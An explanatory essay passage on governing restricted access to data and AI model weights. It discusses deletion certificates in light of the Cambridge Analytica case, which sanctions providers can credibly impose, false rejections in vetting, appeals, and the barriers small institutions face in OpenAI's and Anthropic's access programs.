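In 2014 an app built by Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, collected data from about 300,000 Facebook users who took a personality quiz, and from their friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing data to the company behind Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. After The Guardian reported this in December 2015, Facebook removed the app and demanded certificates of deletion from everyone who had received the data.

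Facebook received the certificates, but in March 2018, just before The Observer and The New York Times published new evidence, it said it had heard that some of the data still existed and suspended those involved. Cambridge Analytica maintained that it had deleted everything. Christopher Wylie, a former employee who had also held the data, said Facebook had only asked him to tick a box on a form and post it back, and had done nothing to check. Facebook sent forensic auditors to Cambridge Analytica's offices only after the scandal broke, and they withdrew at the request of the UK's data protection regulator, which was starting its own search.

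A deletion certificate proves only that someone signed a statement, not that they looked for every copy or that anyone they had shared the data with deleted theirs. It may not cover derivatives either. Kogan's team had turned Facebook data into personality scores, and a recipient could delete the original records while keeping the scores. Similarly, a recipient of restricted weights could delete the original file and keep a fine-tuned model.

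Certificates are still worth requiring because they make a named person responsible, and a false one is a clear breach. They are much more useful with an inventory of copies, backups and derivatives that an auditor can compare with system logs. Even then, nobody can rule out an offline copy, such as one on a memory stick. The provider should also check promptly, while the recipient still wants something from it, rather than wait more than two years as Facebook did.

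### Which sanctions are credible?

Suspension is the most credible sanction because the provider can impose it alone and would lose little by doing so. OpenAI can suspend customers of its trusted-access schemes at its sole discretion, without a refund. Anthropic has made one suspension automatic. If an organisation using its developer console exceeds the limit on users at one of the two higher tiers, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. This penalty is small, but it is nearly certain to be applied. Suspension is much weaker against a recipient who already has a copy of the weights or data, because it stops only updates and future downloads.

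UK Biobank banned several hospitals in 2026, so recipients have reason to take institutional bans seriously. The threat of a ban gives managers and colleagues a reason to supervise the person with access. But a ban also hurts researchers who did nothing wrong, and a provider may be reluctant to ban its largest customer or best-known university. Bans can also encourage institutions to conceal misuse. OpenAI requires its biology customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours, but an institution that expects the same ban whether or not it reports has a good reason to stay quiet. A provider should therefore promise a shorter ban, or none, to institutions that report promptly and cooperate.

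Notice to funders is less reliable because the funder decides what to do about it. The threat may worry a university laboratory that depends on grants, but a company that pays for its own research can ignore it. The agreement should allow the provider to share its findings with funders and let the recipient see them first, so that no one loses a grant over a mistaken accusation.

Agreed damages are the least credible of the four, because a recipient who refuses to pay can force the provider to sue. By the audit arithmetic, deterrence by random audit also needs a penalty of 25 times the gain, but US courts reject a sum that is out of proportion to the provider's likely loss. OpenAI's schemes include an indemnity that makes the customer pay for claims other people bring against OpenAI because of the customer's misuse. The cybersecurity scheme also removes the usual limit on the customer's liability.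 The customer could then have to pay a very large sum, but OpenAI would receive it only if a victim makes a claim and the customer has the money.

A provider can cut off access without a judge's approval, and that loss can be a large enough penalty to deter a breach. If access is worth $100,000 a year to the recipient in the earlier example, a ban of just over five years costs more than the $500,000 that deterrence requires. This works only if the provider keeps supplying something after the first file, such as regular updates or new test questions.

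### Refusals, appeals and small institutions

When few applicants are malicious, vetting, like a classifier, can produce more false alarms than correct rejections. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are malicious, and the provider rejects eight of them along with 5% of the honest applicants. It will turn away about 50 honest people to stop eight malicious ones. That may be justified for a hazardous model, but it is important to have a way to correct mistaken rejections.

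An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* guide, from October, listed reasons for refusal that an applicant can address, such as weak evidence of its identity, and others largely outside its control, such as the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Under the current guide, a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic doesn't mention an appeal to anyone else. OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has wrongly enforced its usage policies, which is different from reviewing a refusal to grant special access.

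For an appeal to be fair, the provider must give a written reason for refusing access, and someone who wasn't involved in the refusal must decide the appeal within a fixed time. Providers may have to withhold some details so that impostors don't learn how to pass the checks, but they can usually say whether the problem was identity, security or the project. If the applicant wants to investigate the provider's own model, someone outside the provider should decide the appeal. If the provider suspects a leak, it should suspend access immediately and hear the recipient's side within days.

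Proving trustworthiness is hardest for small institutions. For Anthropic's Red Team Access, an established security firm can qualify for review with a single recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference or similar document. The difference is reasonable because an accrediting body has already examined the established firm. But both must also carry out background checks and use devices that the organisation controls.

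Some small institutions can't apply at all. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. Credits reduce the cost of using a model, but a volunteer project may still have nobody to handle the paperwork.

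Providers could accept one another's checks, so that a laboratory has to prove its identity and security only once. Larger institutions could also host restricted models for smaller ones and take responsibility for security. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes plans for a platform to demonstrate managed access to biological models, and sees a role for funders and governments as well as developers. Funders that want grant holders to use restricted models safely could pay for the compliance work as part of the grant. One wrong refusal on a shared platform could shut a laboratory out of every model on it, so the platform would need a better appeals process than any single provider has now.
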